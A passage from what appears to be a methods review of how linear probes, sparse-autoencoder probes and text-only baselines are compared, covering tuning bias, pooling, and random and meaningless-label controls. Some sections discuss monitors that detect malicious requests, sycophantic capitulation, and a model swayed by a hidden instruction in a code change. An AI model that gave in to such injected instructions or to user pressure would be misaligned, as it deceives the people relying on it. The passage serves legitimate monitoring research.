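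Buturović also tried a fresh random split for each configuration. The gap was larger than with one fixed split in 11 of 12 medical conditions, although the evidence for this was less consistent. The formula for correlated noise predicts this, because configurations scored on different images share less of their noise, so luck inflates the best score more. The winners' test AUROC was similar under all three procedures, so cross-validation mostly improved the estimate of the winner's performance rather than the choice of winner. Cross-validation needs five times as many model fits, which takes a lot of compute for image networks but is usually practical for linear probes.

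### Unequal search

Configurations usually differ in true quality as well as in validation noise. Suppose their true AUROCs have a standard deviation of 0.03, and the validation noise does too. The best of ten configurations then has a validation score about 0.065 above the average. Half of that gap is noise and half is true quality, so the winner scores about 0.033 above average on fresh test data. If a second method has the same range of configurations but the researcher tries only one, its expected score is the average. The first method then leads by about 0.033, correctly measured on clean test data, even though the two methods are equally good.

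Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed a way to show how much a result depends on search. After running B random configurations, a researcher can estimate the validation score that the best of n would have reached, for every n up to B:

expected best of n = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

The sum runs over the observed scores v, and P is the share of the B configurations that meet the condition. The bracket is the probability that the best of n random draws scores exactly v. For example, if four configurations scored 0.80, 0.84, 0.88 and 0.92, the expected score of one random draw is their average, 0.86. For the best of two draws, the formula weights the scores by 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, which gives an expected score of 0.885. The calculation requires no new training because it uses scores the researcher already has.

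Dodge and colleagues used these curves to compare two classifiers that sort sentences from film reviews into five grades of sentiment. They ran 50 random configurations each of logistic regression on word counts and a convolutional neural network. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than about ten trials, and the network was better with more. In another experiment, they compared three ways of representing words in a text classifier. A simple set of word vectors was best with less than two hours of computing, a pretrained language model with fixed weights was best between about six hours and a day, and fine-tuning that model was best with around ten days. Each ranking is correct for a certain budget, which readers can't determine from a paper that reports only the final score. In a random sample of 50 papers from a 2018 conference, none reported everything that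 Dodge and colleagues recommend.

The formula allows the same configuration to be drawn twice. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this makes the estimate too low on average when n is above one. Their correction averages the best score over all sets of n different configurations. In the example above, there are six possible pairs, and the correction raises the expected best of two from 0.885 to 0.893. In a simulation based on real tuning results with 25 configurations, the uncorrected curves ranked the worse of two neural networks higher once n reached 20.

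Removing the bias can make model comparisons less reliable. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, compared three estimators by bias and variance, and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which model was better. The choice of estimator matters most when n is close to B. Linear probes take little compute, so researchers can often run many more configurations than the largest budget they want to plot, and then the estimates nearly agree.

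A more serious problem for probes is that these curves use validation scores. With a small validation set, the curve rises even if every configuration is equally good. In the first example above, this rise is 0.046 after ten trials. Plotting the test score of the configuration with the best validation score at each number of trials would avoid this.

The number of trials is also only a rough measure of how thoroughly a method was tuned. Ten penalties, five layers and three pooling rules make 150 combinations, so a paper that reports only the ten penalties understates its search. Ten trials can cover the useful range of a single penalty well, but if a method has eight settings, ten random trials leave most combinations untested.

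### Identical settings can also be unfair

Researchers sometimes avoid the question of budgets by training every method with the same fixed settings. A study of seizure detection shows why this doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Its neural networks read electrical recordings of the brain (EEG), but its test is close to those used in interpretability research, with linear probes comparing two versions of a network's internal representations by AUROC.

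Dani and Liebe (2026) reported that a short round of extra training on unlabelled recordings improved two pretrained networks, BIOT and CBraMod. Linear probes on the adapted networks beat probes on the original ones by 0.362 and 0.295 AUROC. Johny and Sankoorikal (2026), in *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*, reran the published code and found two problems. By default, the code started the extra training from random weights, while the baseline used the pretrained ones. The CBraMod probe also took its input from a layer meant for reconstructing the signal, with dropout still adding random noise.

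Correcting the starting weights and the probe's input reduced the large gains on the original data split to −0.006 for BIOT and 0.000 for CBraMod, before any change in the amount of search. No configuration that Johny and Sankoorikal tried reproduced the whole original table, so they can't be certain that these two problems fully explain the original results.

BIOT still showed smaller gains in other tests, where tuning did matter. The first column below uses the same fixed settings for both versions of the network, with a single learning rate and ten passes over the data. The other two columns use the same search over learning rates and penalties for both versions, with the best settings chosen on validation data.

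| Test data | Gain with the fixed recipe | Gain with 16 settings each | Gain with 30 settings each |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHB-MIT, several patient splits | +0.019 | −0.005 | −0.005 |
| Siena, several patient splits | +0.092 | +0.002 | +0.017 |
| Siena with filtered signals | +0.041 | +0.007 | −0.001 |
| CHB-MIT, original split, rescaled signals | +0.088 | +0.009 | +0.006 |

The first column uses the same recipe for both versions, but it suited the adapted version better. On the Siena recordings, the recipe left the original BIOT network's probe badly undertrained. Tuning the probe raised that network's score from 0.513 to 0.736, an increase more than twice as large as the apparent benefit of adaptation. Adaptation had made the representations easier to learn from in ten passes, but not necessarily more informative. Two stronger forms of adaptation showed gains of about 0.21 under the fixed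 recipe, but only 0.024 and 0.031 after tuning.

The tuned results don't rule out a benefit from adaptation. Some of the confidence intervals include a worthwhile gain, and about 86% of the selected hyperparameter settings were at the edge of the range searched, so a wider search might have found better ones. Johny and Sankoorikal therefore also fitted logistic regressions to convergence in two of the BIOT settings, and again did not demonstrate an improvement.

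If every entry of a language model's activations is ten times larger, a probe's weights can be ten times smaller, so the same L2 penalty is effectively 100 times weaker. Raw activations and SAE latents are on different scales, so a shared penalty strength can easily suit one and not the other. To compare them fairly, researchers need to tune the penalty separately for each, with equal search effort.

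### The 113-dataset study

Kantamneni and colleagues designed their comparison of SAE probes and ordinary probes with both faults in mind. Their 113 yes-or-no tasks include recognising front-page headlines, positive film reviews, Python code and sentences that follow logically from others. The test sets average 1,945 examples, and none has fewer than 100. The main experiments use the last token at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B.

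The baselines were five classifiers on the raw activations:

| Classifier | What the researchers tuned |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | L2 penalty |
| PCA, then logistic regression | Number of components kept |
| Nearest neighbours | Number of neighbours |
| XGBoost, a set of decision trees | Eight settings, including the number and depth of trees |
| Small neural network | Depth, width, learning rate and weight decay |

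Each of the five baseline classifiers got ten settings, for a total of 50 configurations per dataset. The SAE probes used only logistic regression, with ten penalties, three dictionary sizes, and either 16 or 128 latents. If the researchers combined all of these, the SAE probes had 60 configurations, about as many as the baselines, although the baselines covered more types of classifier.

In the "quiver of arrows" test, adding SAE probes to the practitioner's baselines can change the test AUROC only on datasets where an SAE probe wins the validation comparison. With plentiful, balanced data, an SAE probe won on 14 of the 113 datasets, so even a gain of 0.02 on each would have raised the overall average by only 0.0025. The average fell slightly, so the SAE probes must have done worse on those 14 datasets, on average, than the baselines they replaced.

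Kantamneni and colleagues expected this when data was plentiful, and looked for an advantage in harder conditions:

| Condition | Range | How they chose the method | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 training examples | Validation AUROC | Slightly worse with SAE probes available |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 examples, in 20 steps | Validation AUROC | No meaningful gain at any size |
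| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positives, in 19 steps | Validation AUROC | No meaningful gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of labels flipped, in 11 steps | Fixed in advance | SAE probe worse than logistic regression |

The same overall pattern appeared on Llama-3.1-8B, apart from a few datasets where SAE probes did unusually well. SAE probes also often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed systematically from the training data.

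The results for scarce data need careful interpretation because validation can hardly distinguish methods with so few examples. With two or three examples, the researchers chose settings by AUROC on the training set itself. With slightly more, they used cross-validation, but many methods still reached a perfect score. They broke ties in favour of SAE probes, so they selected SAE probes in most cases at the smallest sizes. At those sizes, the experiment was close to a direct comparison between an SAE probe and the best baseline, and the SAE probe still brought no average gain. The results are weaker evidence on whether a practitioner with five examples could tell which method to use.

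In the label-noise test, where the validation labels were unreliable too, the single SAE probe used 128 latents from the smallest dictionary. Measured against clean test labels, it had a higher AUROC than logistic regression on many datasets, but these gains didn't make up for its losses on others.

The quiver test may itself be biased, because each added method is another chance for a lucky validation score. Adding methods can therefore lower the test score, even though it can never lower the best validation score. Kantamneni and colleagues note that this may penalise SAE probes, since they added several of these probes at once. But the baseline also did better in all four conditions when they compared it directly with the best SAE probe, without the quiver.

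They also compared eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024 to see whether newer ones make better probes. For each design, they averaged test AUROC over the datasets and kept the highest average among dictionaries with different numbers of active latents. Because this selects on test data, designs with more dictionaries could look better by luck. The slight upward trend over time was not statistically significant, so the selection didn't lead to a false claim of progress.

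### How the pooling result reversed

Kantamneni and colleagues investigated pooling in three steps, and the apparent value of SAE probes changed at each one.

When SAE probes and baselines both used only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when only the SAE probes used pooling, taking the maximum of each of 128 latents across tokens. From this comparison alone, a paper could have reported that a better pooling rule makes SAE probes much more useful.

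The third step was to improve the baseline with attention pooling, which computes

score = Σₜ aₜ (v · hₜ), with aₜ = exp(q · hₜ) / Σₛ exp(q · hₛ)

Here hₜ is the activation at token t, the vector q determines how much weight each token gets, and the vector v scores the token. Both vectors are learned in training, so a token that mentions the concept can get nearly all the weight, wherever it is in the text. The last-token or pooled version was then chosen for each side using validation data. The SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%, reversing about three-fifths of the increase from the second step.

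The datasets differ in how much pooling helps:

| Task | Last-token baseline | Best of six SAE probes | Attention-pooled baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising headlines about Iran | 0.991 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Judging answers about everyday physics | 0.885 | 0.854 | 0.903 |

On the headlines, most of the best SAE probe's lead over the baseline disappears when the baseline can also use every token. Against a baseline that can't, the probe appears to make only half or even a quarter as many ordering errors. On the physics questions, the best SAE probe scores below both baselines. The six SAE probes use different pooling rules and dictionaries, and choosing the best of them by test AUROC slightly favours the SAE probes.

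The study didn't include attention pooling trained on SAE latents, so it doesn't show how SAE probes would perform with the same learned pooling.

### Two more favourable results

The Anthropic result that prompted these pooling experiments was more mixed than its reputation suggests. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained probes on synthetic prompts to detect harmful prompts about biological weapons. In most experiments they chose the penalty on held-out prompts of the same kind. They tested the probes on several other synthetic sets and one set written by humans. With maximum pooling, SAE probes did about as well on the synthetic sets as probes on raw activations, or slightly better. On the human prompts, ordinary last-token probes did better. An experiment with a larger dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet gave a similar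 pattern.

The best pooling rule therefore depended on the test set, and choosing a rule by validating on synthetic prompts would have given the wrong one for human prompts. Bricken and colleagues suggest that maximum pooling may overfit to synthetic text because it gives the classifier about 100 times as many active latents per prompt. They also suggest that attention pooling might improve both kinds of probe. Kantamneni and colleagues later added it, but only to the baseline.

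The SAE probes also benefited from choices other than the number of penalties tried. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with extra biology text, which improved SAE probes on every test set except the human one. Adding this text is a form of tuning with no equivalent for a probe on raw activations, though it is reasonable if the goal is the best biology detector. Bricken and colleagues presented the work as preliminary and called raw activations a strong baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues couldn't rerun the comparison because they had no access to the data, so they could not rule out that SAE probes are better on that task.

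Kantamneni and his co-author Joshua Engels had also reached a more favourable conclusion in an earlier online post, which compared the methods on over 60 datasets and judged SAE probes a useful addition to practitioners' tools. SAE probes beat the baselines in 27% of the combinations of dataset and training size, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 examples. With 30% of the labels flipped, they won on more than 40% of datasets, and with more noise they won on over 60%. A note at the top of the post now says that the results have become substantially more negative.

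Selection on the test set doesn't explain the change, because in the post it mostly favoured the baselines. For each case, Subhash and Josh picked the best of five baselines by test AUROC, which they acknowledged was cheating in the baselines' favour. They also used test results to pick the SAE, but they chose a single SAE for all the datasets, so chance could inflate its score much less.

A more likely explanation is that the later study addressed a different question. A win rate of 27% means that SAE probes are sometimes better, but a practitioner can benefit only by identifying those cases from validation data, which is what the later study tested. Some wins may also be noise. If an SAE probe were truly 0.02 worse on every dataset, and the measured difference had a standard deviation of 0.03, it would still win on about 25% of them. The post reported that both the wins and the losses were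 largest at small training sizes, as one would expect if results there are mostly more variable.

### The choice of layer, and the study by its own standard

Kantamneni and colleagues argue that researchers should put as much effort into baselines as into the methods they test. Their own study departs from this in a few places, not always in favour of the same side.

They shortlisted SAEs by average test AUROC, which they acknowledge is a slight leak of test data. The leak favours the SAE probes, so it can't explain why they lost, and its effect is small. If each of the 113 datasets has independent noise of 0.03, the average has noise of about 0.003, and choosing the best of 80 equally good SAEs would inflate the winner's average by about 0.007. They also kept three dictionary sizes instead of the single best one, to limit how much the test data influenced their decisions.

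The limit of ten hyperparameter combinations may also have helped the SAE probes, since ten random draws can't cover XGBoost's eight hyperparameters well. More tuning could have made that baseline stronger. The effect was probably small, because plain logistic regression was the best baseline more often than any other.

The choice of layer 20, where the baselines did best, instead favours the baselines. In the online discussion, a commenter objected that some tasks might have a few clear latents at another layer, and proposed adding every method at a range of layers to the quiver. A reply agreed that the choice somewhat favoured the baselines but doubted that it made a big difference. Neither commenter had results for SAE probes at other layers, so the objection remains unresolved.

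The choice of layer can change how methods rank. In the AxBench results for the larger Gemma model, ReFT-r1 leads the linear probe by 0.033 at layer 20 and trails it by 0.073 at layer 31. A paper that tested only one of those layers would have reported a clear winner, but the winner would have depended on the layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, Kantamneni and colleagues found that the baselines' best layer led by only a slim margin. This suggests that the exact layer matters little for ordinary probes, but it doesn't show that the same is true of sparse probes.

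The commenter's proposal would test the objection directly, but it would make selection harder. With five layers, the baselines alone would have 250 configurations per dataset, and a training set of 1,024 examples leaves only about 205 for validation. At an AUROC near 0.90, the noise on a balanced set of that size is about 0.02, so many of the extra choices would be due to luck. A simpler test would keep the baselines at layer 20 and choose one layer for the SAE probes by their average validation AUROC across all the datasets. Both methods would then use a layer that suits them, with almost no added risk of a lucky choice.

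## Text-only and random baselines

A probe can have matched labels, fair tuning and a high AUROC without needing anything the model has learned. Suppose a probe separates texts about the Golden Gate Bridge from other texts with an AUROC of 0.99. The activations must contain enough information to tell the texts apart, but a program that searches for the words "Golden Gate" might also score 0.99. If it does, the probe's score is not evidence that the model's processing contributed anything.

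Researchers use three controls to test for this:

| Control | What the researcher changes | What a high score on the control suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only classifier | Uses the words instead of the activations | Wording alone is enough on this test |
| Random weights | Replaces learned weights, in the model or in the method, with random ones | The score depends little on what those weights had learned |
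| Meaningless labels | Trains the same probe on arbitrary labels | The probe can score well by memorising |

### Word classifiers

Text-only classifiers often weight their word counts by TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). In its simplest form, the weight of a word in a text is

count in the text × ln(number of texts / number of texts with the word)

If "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" were the whole collection, "how", "can", "I", "kill" and "a" would have a weight of ln(2/2) = 0 because they appear in both sentences. "Python", "process" and "person" each appear in one sentence, where their weight would be ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The alarming word "kill" would have no influence because it doesn't distinguish the sentences. Standard software smooths the formula so that common words keep some weight.

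Word classifiers do well when the positive examples share a vocabulary. In AxBench, a bag of words reached a mean AUROC of 0.914, within 0.03 of the best methods. Sycophancy is another example. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) builds conversations in which a user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, the assistant disagrees, and the user pushes back. It trains probes to detect whether the model's next reply gives in, and a TF-IDF classifier on the text of the replies.

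| Model | What the user stated | Probe | TF-IDF classifier | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | False claim | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinion | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | False claim | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinion | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.08 |

These margins come from rounded scores. Baez and colleagues give them as 0.01 to 0.03 for Gemma and 0.03 to 0.08 for Llama.

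The text classifier's success isn't surprising, given how the dataset was made. A language model cut each reply down to the part that best showed whether the assistant had given in, and GPT-5 then labelled the conversation by reading it. The labels therefore describe something visible in the text, and a phrase such as "You are absolutely right" is strong evidence that the assistant gave in. A human annotator agreed with 88% of the labels in a sample, so some of the remaining errors may come from wrong labels. For Gemma, the results give little reason to think that the probe detects anything except the wording.

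The text baseline also matters for the paper's main conclusion. On Llama, a probe trained on false claims scored only 0.61 on opinions, and one trained on opinions scored 0.70 on false claims. Baez and colleagues infer that Llama represents the two kinds of sycophancy differently. But the model might just use different phrases in the two cases. Training the TF-IDF classifier on each dataset and testing it on the other would help to tell these explanations apart. If its score fell as much as the probe's, different wording could explain the result.

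### Probes for malicious requests

Wang and colleagues made a broader criticism of this kind in *False Sense of Security* (2026). They found that probes for detecting malicious requests relied on trigger words and the phrasing of instructions. Simple word-count classifiers did just as well, and neither method worked on new kinds of data. If this is true of such probes in general, a developer gains nothing by using activations for this task.

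*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested the criticism on prompts designed to defeat word classifiers. The two sentences about killing come from this set, XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones that use the same alarming words. Tsatsos divided the prompts into eight groups, each pairing safe prompts with their unsafe counterparts, and always tested on a group left out of training, so a classifier might have to classify the "Python" prompt when that word was not in its training data.

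He then trained each classifier on all of XSTest and tested it on OR-Bench, whose safe prompts sound harmful. The table compares the probes with his best text-only classifier, which counts sequences of three to five characters. That classifier scored 0.728 on XSTest and 0.640 on OR-Bench.

| Model | Probe on XSTest | Margin | Probe on OR-Bench | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.15 | 0.747 | 0.11 |
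| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.18 | 0.669 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.17 | 0.702 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.20 | 0.840 | 0.20 |

On XSTest, the probes clearly use more than the word statistics available to the text classifier. On OR-Bench, most of their advantage over the classifier disappears for two of the four models. With their default threshold, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts, compared with at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Tsatsos concludes that they partly detect the appearance of harm. His results therefore support a weaker version of the criticism by Wang and colleagues, in which probes detect more than trigger words but still depend a lot on how a request sounds.

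Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, ran the same control on a different target. They trained probes on the internal state of classifiers that label a prompt and its response as safe or unsafe, to predict when a classifier's verdict was wrong. They then reversed the verdicts that the probe flagged as likely wrong. Across six combinations of classifier and dataset, these reversals caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe items that the classifier had labeled safe. A TF-IDF classifier trained to do the same job caught 3% to 59%, and did worse than the probe in all twelve comparisons.

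The different target probably explains much of this. These are the items the safety classifier missed, so many with obvious trigger words had already been removed. The probe also reads the internal state of the system whose mistakes it has to predict, which could show that a case was close. However, the share of these items that a method catches depends on how readily it reverses verdicts, so AUROC or a fixed rate of wrongly blocked items would give a cleaner comparison.

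### The margin over the strongest text baseline

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) scores every probe by its margin over the strongest text baseline instead of by its accuracy alone. He studied how small models either refuse or make up an answer when they can't answer a factual question. His probes read the activations at the end of the question, before the model writes anything.

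He compared each probe with four logistic regressions that had no access to activations. One used TF-IDF, another used simple features such as the length of the question and the year it mentions, and the other two added its subject and how difficult he expected it to be. The margin is then

margin = accuracy of the probe at its best layer − accuracy of the best of the four baselines

The benefit is clearest for a probe on Qwen3-1.7B that predicts whether a question is about events after the model's training data ended. The probe was 98.2% accurate, but a baseline reached 95.2% because nearly all of these questions mention a year. The probe's accuracy is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model represents the limits of its knowledge. Another probe on the same model, which predicts whether an answer will be correct, beat the baseline by only 2.4 percentage points, and on obscure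 questions it did 2.5 points worse than the best baseline.

Probes that predict whether the model will refuse or make up an answer had larger margins: 7.4 points on Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B. On Llama 3.2 3B the margin was 2.2 points, within the variation between test folds. These results are consistent with the idea that a model's upcoming decision is harder to predict from the question than a property of the question itself is.

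Small margins need careful interpretation because the probe's score is the best of 29 layers, while the baseline score is the best of only four classifiers. The expected margin is therefore slightly above zero even when activations add nothing. Kazei tested this by shuffling the labels and concluded that margins of about one point should not count as evidence.

When scores are close to 100%, a small margin can also be a large improvement. Going from 95.2% to 98.2%, for example, removes more than half of the errors. Readers therefore need both scores as well as the difference between them.

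In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) add another simple baseline, the position of a passage. They trained probes to recognise eight kinds of step in a model's written reasoning, such as recalling a formula or doing arithmetic. Final answers come at the end and restatements of the problem usually come early, so a classifier given only the position can do quite well. On Qwen3-8B, position alone gave a mean AUROC of 0.718, the better of two word classifiers gave 0.849, and the probe gave 0.937. Across three models, the probes beat the word classifiers by 0.041 to 0.097.

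### Matching the text baseline

A weak text baseline can inflate the margin, just as a poorly tuned probe can make a new method look good by comparison. On XSTest, a text baseline that counted single words had an AUROC of 0.679, while one that counted character sequences had an AUROC of 0.728. If Tsatsos had tried only single words, he would have reported margins about 0.05 larger.

The number of training labels also affects the comparison. A word classifier has to learn a separate weight for every word, and many words in a new prompt will have appeared rarely or never in a training set of 450 prompts. A probe benefits from the model's pretraining, which can give similar activations to words with similar meanings. Text baselines may therefore gain more from extra labels, as the classifiers without activations did in Goyal and colleagues' lie-detection experiments.

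An advantage with few labels supports the claim that a method is a useful tool if the user can't collect more labels. Supporting the claim that the text doesn't contain the information requires a text classifier trained on as much data as possible, since a poor score might only mean that the classifier had too few examples.

The two methods should also use the same text. Baez and colleagues took activations from the end of the conversation, where they can carry information from every earlier turn, but trained the TF-IDF classifier only on the replies. Some of the probe's margin could come from information in the user's messages. Training another TF-IDF classifier on the whole conversation would test this.

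### What a tie means

A classifier that counts single words, such as one using TF-IDF, ignores word order, so it must give "The bridge is safe, not closed" and "The bridge is closed, not safe" the same score. A probe that separates the two sentences uses information that the word counts lack. But the model computed its activations from the text, so a good enough text classifier could in principle match any probe for a property of the input. Beating TF-IDF therefore doesn't show that a probe would beat a language model that reads the text.

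If the probe and the word classifier tie, the test gives no evidence that the probe needed the model's learned representation. For someone choosing a tool, a tie is usually a reason to prefer the word classifier, which takes almost no compute to run and doesn't need access to activations.

A probe and a word classifier can tie even if the probe doesn't rely on words and the activations contain other information. The probe may detect the meaning of a request while the word classifier detects phrases that happen to go with that meaning in the test data. Both scores may also be close to the limit set by wrong labels.

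To distinguish these cases, researchers need texts whose wording suggests the wrong answer. Jeong and colleagues tested their probes on passages containing words typical of a different kind of reasoning step. The mean AUROC was 0.919 for Qwen3-8B and 0.884 for Qwen2.5-7B, so the probes were not responding only to those words. This is better evidence than the margin on ordinary test data, where the wording usually matches the meaning.

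### How much the original activations add

Word counts are a weak way to read a text, so a stronger control would give the text to a capable language model. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, October 2026) does something close to this. It tests whether a monitor benefits from the activations that produced a model's answer, or could do as well with activations from the same model processing a slightly different version of the conversation.

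Oldfield and colleagues' monitors predict whether a model would have answered differently without outside influence. In one task, the model judges whether someone behaved badly, and the user hints at the answer they want. In the other, the model decides whether to accept a proposed code change that contains a hidden instruction to accept it. The researchers ran each case with and without the influence, and kept those in which the influenced model gave the intended answer.

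Each monitor is a small set of extra weights trained inside the model under study. These weights become active only after the conversation ends, so the monitor can use the activations from the whole conversation without changing them. To check that monitors can detect information absent from the text, Oldfield and colleagues either added a random vector to the activations or subtracted it. The monitors learned to distinguish the two cases.

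They then trained separate monitors on the original conversations and on three altered versions. One paraphrased the input, another put the whole conversation into a single user message, and the third added a system prompt to the otherwise unchanged conversation. The labels always described what happened in the original run. They also tested a much simpler score, the difference between the model's logits for its two possible answers. The table gives AUROC, averaged over five runs.

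| Input to the monitor | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference only | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Paraphrased conversation | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Conversation in one message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Conversation with a system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Original conversation | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The monitors with the original activations had the highest mean AUROC in every setting, but they beat the strongest altered version by at most 0.014. Most of their success therefore didn't depend on the computations that produced the answer. The gap to the paraphrased version was larger, but it doesn't isolate the value of those computations, because paraphrasing also removes the exact wording, which may have influenced the answer.

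The logit difference does well for a single number. If the model only slightly preferred the suggested answer, the hint is more likely to have changed its answer. A monitor with access to a model's internals should therefore have to beat both a text classifier and the model's own confidence. Sandoval and Topcu also tested this kind of baseline, and found that a probe using only the safety classifier's confidence caught fewer of the missed unsafe items than one using the classifier's internal state, by 9 to 49 percentage points.

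Oldfield and colleagues' altered versions still use activations from the same model, so the small margin doesn't show that activations in general are useless. The margin is also an average over many cases where the altered conversation probably leads to the same behaviour as the original. Oldfield and colleagues report a notably larger benefit from the original activations on examples where paraphrasing the input changes the model's behaviour. These activations would be expected to help most there, because the monitor has to predict behaviour specific to the original wording and run.

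### Meaningless labels

A probe can also score well because of its own capacity to learn. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed measuring this with control tasks, which give every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label, so that "bridge" might always be 1 and "river" always 0. The language model has learned nothing about these labels, so a probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorising its label. Memorising also works on the test set because the same words recur there. Hewitt and Liang called the gap between accuracy on the real task and on the control task the probe's selectivity. A probe with high accuracy but low selectivity may have memorised much of the real task as well.

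Shuffling the labels of whole texts can reveal faults in the experiment. Nothing learned from shuffled training labels should help on new texts, so the test AUROC should be about 0.5 on average. A much higher value suggests a fault, such as duplicate texts in the training and test sets or choosing the layer by test score.

Control tasks seem to favour simple probes, but later researchers disputed that preference. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) notes that, according to information-theoretic accounts of probing, more powerful probes reveal more of the structure in a representation. In Lee and Kondor's own experiments, probes that could multiply two directions together beat linear probes by 0.168 to 0.200 AUROC on a task that required checking whether tokens agree with each other.

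Lee and Kondor argue that probes should be simple, since a probe that can learn any function may get its score from its own computation. They want a family of probes to have limited capacity and to be able to give the same scores if the coordinates of the activations change. They prove that only polynomials up to some fixed degree meet their formal version of these conditions, with linear probes as the simplest useful case. A more powerful probe therefore needs an equally powerful control when methods are compared, because a quadratic probe that beats a linear word classifier may do so because of its quadratic terms.

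Meaningless labels can also serve as a baseline for measurements other than AUROC. Tsatsos found that distilling a reasoning model from a base model rotated the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts by 30° to 35°. He also built 38 directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and distillation rotated them by similar amounts. The rotation of the safety direction alone therefore doesn't show that distillation particularly affects how the model represents safety.

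### Random weights and frozen sparse autoencoders

Researchers can randomise either the language model or the interpretability method. If a probe does as well on an untrained model as on the trained one, its score doesn't depend on anything the model learned. The probe can still have a high AUROC, because even random layers pass on information about which words are in the text. Randomising the method instead shows how much the method's training contributes. This matters most for SAEs, which take a lot of compute to train.

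In February 2026, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary SAEs with three versions that kept the encoder or the decoder random, or nearly so:

- a frozen decoder, with random directions that never change, and a trained encoder;
- a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points;
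- a frozen encoder, with random encoder vectors, so that training sets only the thresholds and the decoder.

The table gives results for one common SAE design, BatchTopK, with 73,728 latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Explained variance measures how well the SAE reconstructs the model's activations. For sparse probing, Korznikov and colleagues trained probes on the best one or five SAE latents and measured accuracy, where chance is 0.50. Causal editing tests whether swapping latents can change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others.

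| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model describe a sample of latents and then use the descriptions to predict which texts would activate those latents. Its accuracy was 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. They conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, and that current metrics aren't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

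The word "match" is too strong. The headline comparison picks the best frozen version separately for each metric, and no single version in the table does well on all of them. The frozen decoder comes closest to the trained SAE on probing but is far behind on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder equals the trained SAE on editing but is 0.062 behind on probing with one latent. Across two models, three layers and two SAE designs, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons with one latent and in 20 of 30 editing comparisons. Each comparison used only three training runs per version, so the comparisons without a significant difference are weak evidence that the versions perform equally well.

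For concept detection, the frozen encoder is the most relevant control, because the encoder computes each latent's value. The frozen decoder gave the closest match on probing, but its encoder is trained in the normal way. With a random encoder, accuracy with one latent falls from 0.721 to 0.638, which removes over a third of the SAE's advantage over chance. Training therefore helps an SAE detect these concepts, but much less than a comparison of the trained SAE with chance would suggest.

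Random latents can do this well partly because there are so many of them. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and the best of 73,728 random directions in that space has a cosine similarity of about 0.09 with any given concept direction. If the two classes are four standard deviations apart along the concept direction, and the noise is equal in all directions, that random direction gives an AUROC of about 0.60. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which makes a useful random latent easier to find.

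One defence of SAEs is that groups of latents represent a concept together, so tests of single latents miss what training adds. Korznikov and colleagues reply that researchers usually label and steer latents one at a time, and that with five latents the best frozen version stays within 3.0% to 7.9% of the trained SAE. But the table gives the defence some support, because the gap to the best frozen version grows from 0.029 with one latent to 0.052 with five.

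They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a judgment of SAEs themselves. A comparison of detectors should therefore report an SAE's score beside that of a frozen-encoder SAE with the same dictionary size, sparsity and labels for choosing latents. Without that control, a reader can't tell how much of the score comes from training and how much from choosing among tens of thousands of directions.

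## Whether a ranking carries over to other data, concepts and models

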